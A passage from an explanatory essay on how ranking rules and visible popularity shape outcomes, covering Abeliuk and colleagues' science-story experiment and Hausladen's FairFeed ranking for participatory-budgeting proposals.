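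*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that comes close to a test of hidden scores, although the researchers hid the scores throughout, not just at the start. They recruited 1,621 people through online advertisements. Each person chose one of ten science stories to read and could then recommend it. As in Music Lab, the researchers divided participants among separate worlds, in this case 16 worlds of about 100 people each.

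The researchers compared four rules, using four worlds for each. One rule ranked stories by total recommendations. Two ranked them by estimated quality, which was the share of people opening a story who then recommended it. The site recorded which stories each person opened, so this didn't have to be inferred. Where scores were visible, a bar showed each story's popularity relative to that of the most popular story.

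| Order of the stories | Popularity bars | Gini coefficient | Average share of recommendations for the top story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recommended first | Shown | 0.57 | 50% |
| Highest estimated quality first | Shown | 0.52 | 35% |
| Highest estimated quality first | Hidden | 0.45 | 27% |
| Random | Hidden | 0.35 | 19% |

Under popularity ranking, a different story finished first in each of the four worlds, and in two of them the winner had low estimated quality. Under quality ranking with visible bars, the winner was always one of the same two stories, both with similarly high estimated quality. Stories' shares of recommendations also differed significantly less between worlds than under popularity ranking.

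Hiding the bars made recommendations more equal, with no detectable increase in predictability. With only four worlds per rule, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 50 worlds per rule to confirm a difference of the size they observed.

Part of quality ranking's success came from the study's design. The researchers estimated quality from all 16 worlds together, so every world with quality ranking showed the same order at any moment, while each world with popularity ranking developed its own. Sharing one order would make worlds more alike even if the order were wrong. A real site also has only one world from which to estimate quality.

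The quality estimates were also noisy. Most stories' rates lay roughly between 35% and 50%, and each story had about 160 readers on average, so chance alone could produce much of that spread. The "low-quality" winners may therefore have been about as good as the others.

The method also assumes that position and popularity affect what people open but not what they recommend after reading. Abeliuk and colleagues found no sign of such an effect on recommendations, which agrees with Music Lab but not with the earlier experiment on 100 science stories, where readers recommended a larger share of the stories they opened when scores were visible. However, Abeliuk and colleagues had only about 40 readers per story under each rule, too few to rule out a moderate effect. If the effect exists, dividing recommendations by openings does not remove the herding.

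### A feed that doesn't reward popularity

If voters use a list only to find candidates, and their votes decide the outcome later, the list doesn't have to put the best items first. Participatory budgeting, in which residents propose public projects and vote on which to fund, is an example. In Munich's 2025 round, the city displayed 459 proposals, and the 20 with the most likes went on to a final vote.

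*Fair Feed Ranking for Participatory Budgeting* (Hausladen, 2026) proposes FairFeed, a feed that ranks proposals without using likes or comments. A proposal starts at 1 if it matches a resident's declared interests and 0.3 if it doesn't. It gains 0.5 if it has had less than half the average exposure, and loses up to 1.5 as other residents reject it. An underexposed proposal on another topic scores at most 0.8, so it cannot rank above a matching proposal that nobody has rejected.

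Hausladen tested FairFeed on simulated residents, using Munich's numbers of proposals and participants. Every proposal got at least half the views it would have had if views were split equally. Only 7% to 8% of proposals reached that level when the feed put the newest or the most-commented first. With random order, which was already the default on all the city sites Hausladen examined, 98% did. On this measure, FairFeed's boost for underexposed proposals therefore adds little to what those sites already do.

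FairFeed had a clearer advantage in votes. Simulated residents supported an average of 1.4 proposals besides the one that brought them to the site, compared with about 0.7 under the other three rules. The gain comes mainly from matching proposals to residents' interests, since random order spread views almost as widely without gaining votes. It also depends on the assumption that residents care much less about proposals outside their interests.

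The boost could fill the feed with weak proposals if obscure ones tend to be worse. In the main simulation, Hausladen assumed that they are no worse on average. Without this assumption, the quality of the least-seen quarter of proposals fell from 0.31 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the quality of the final shortlist did not. The feed also ignores likes, which could help residents find good proposals.

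Rejections restore some of that information, but they also make attacks easier. In the simulation, they raised the average quality of the shortlist from 0.41 to 0.48 when residents used them sparingly. But an attacker needed only 25 verified identities to get a weak proposal onto the shortlist when they could reject rivals, compared with 36 when they could not. Hausladen has built a prototype of the screens on which residents declare their interests, and plans a study with real people of whether those declarations are accurate enough to rank proposals by.
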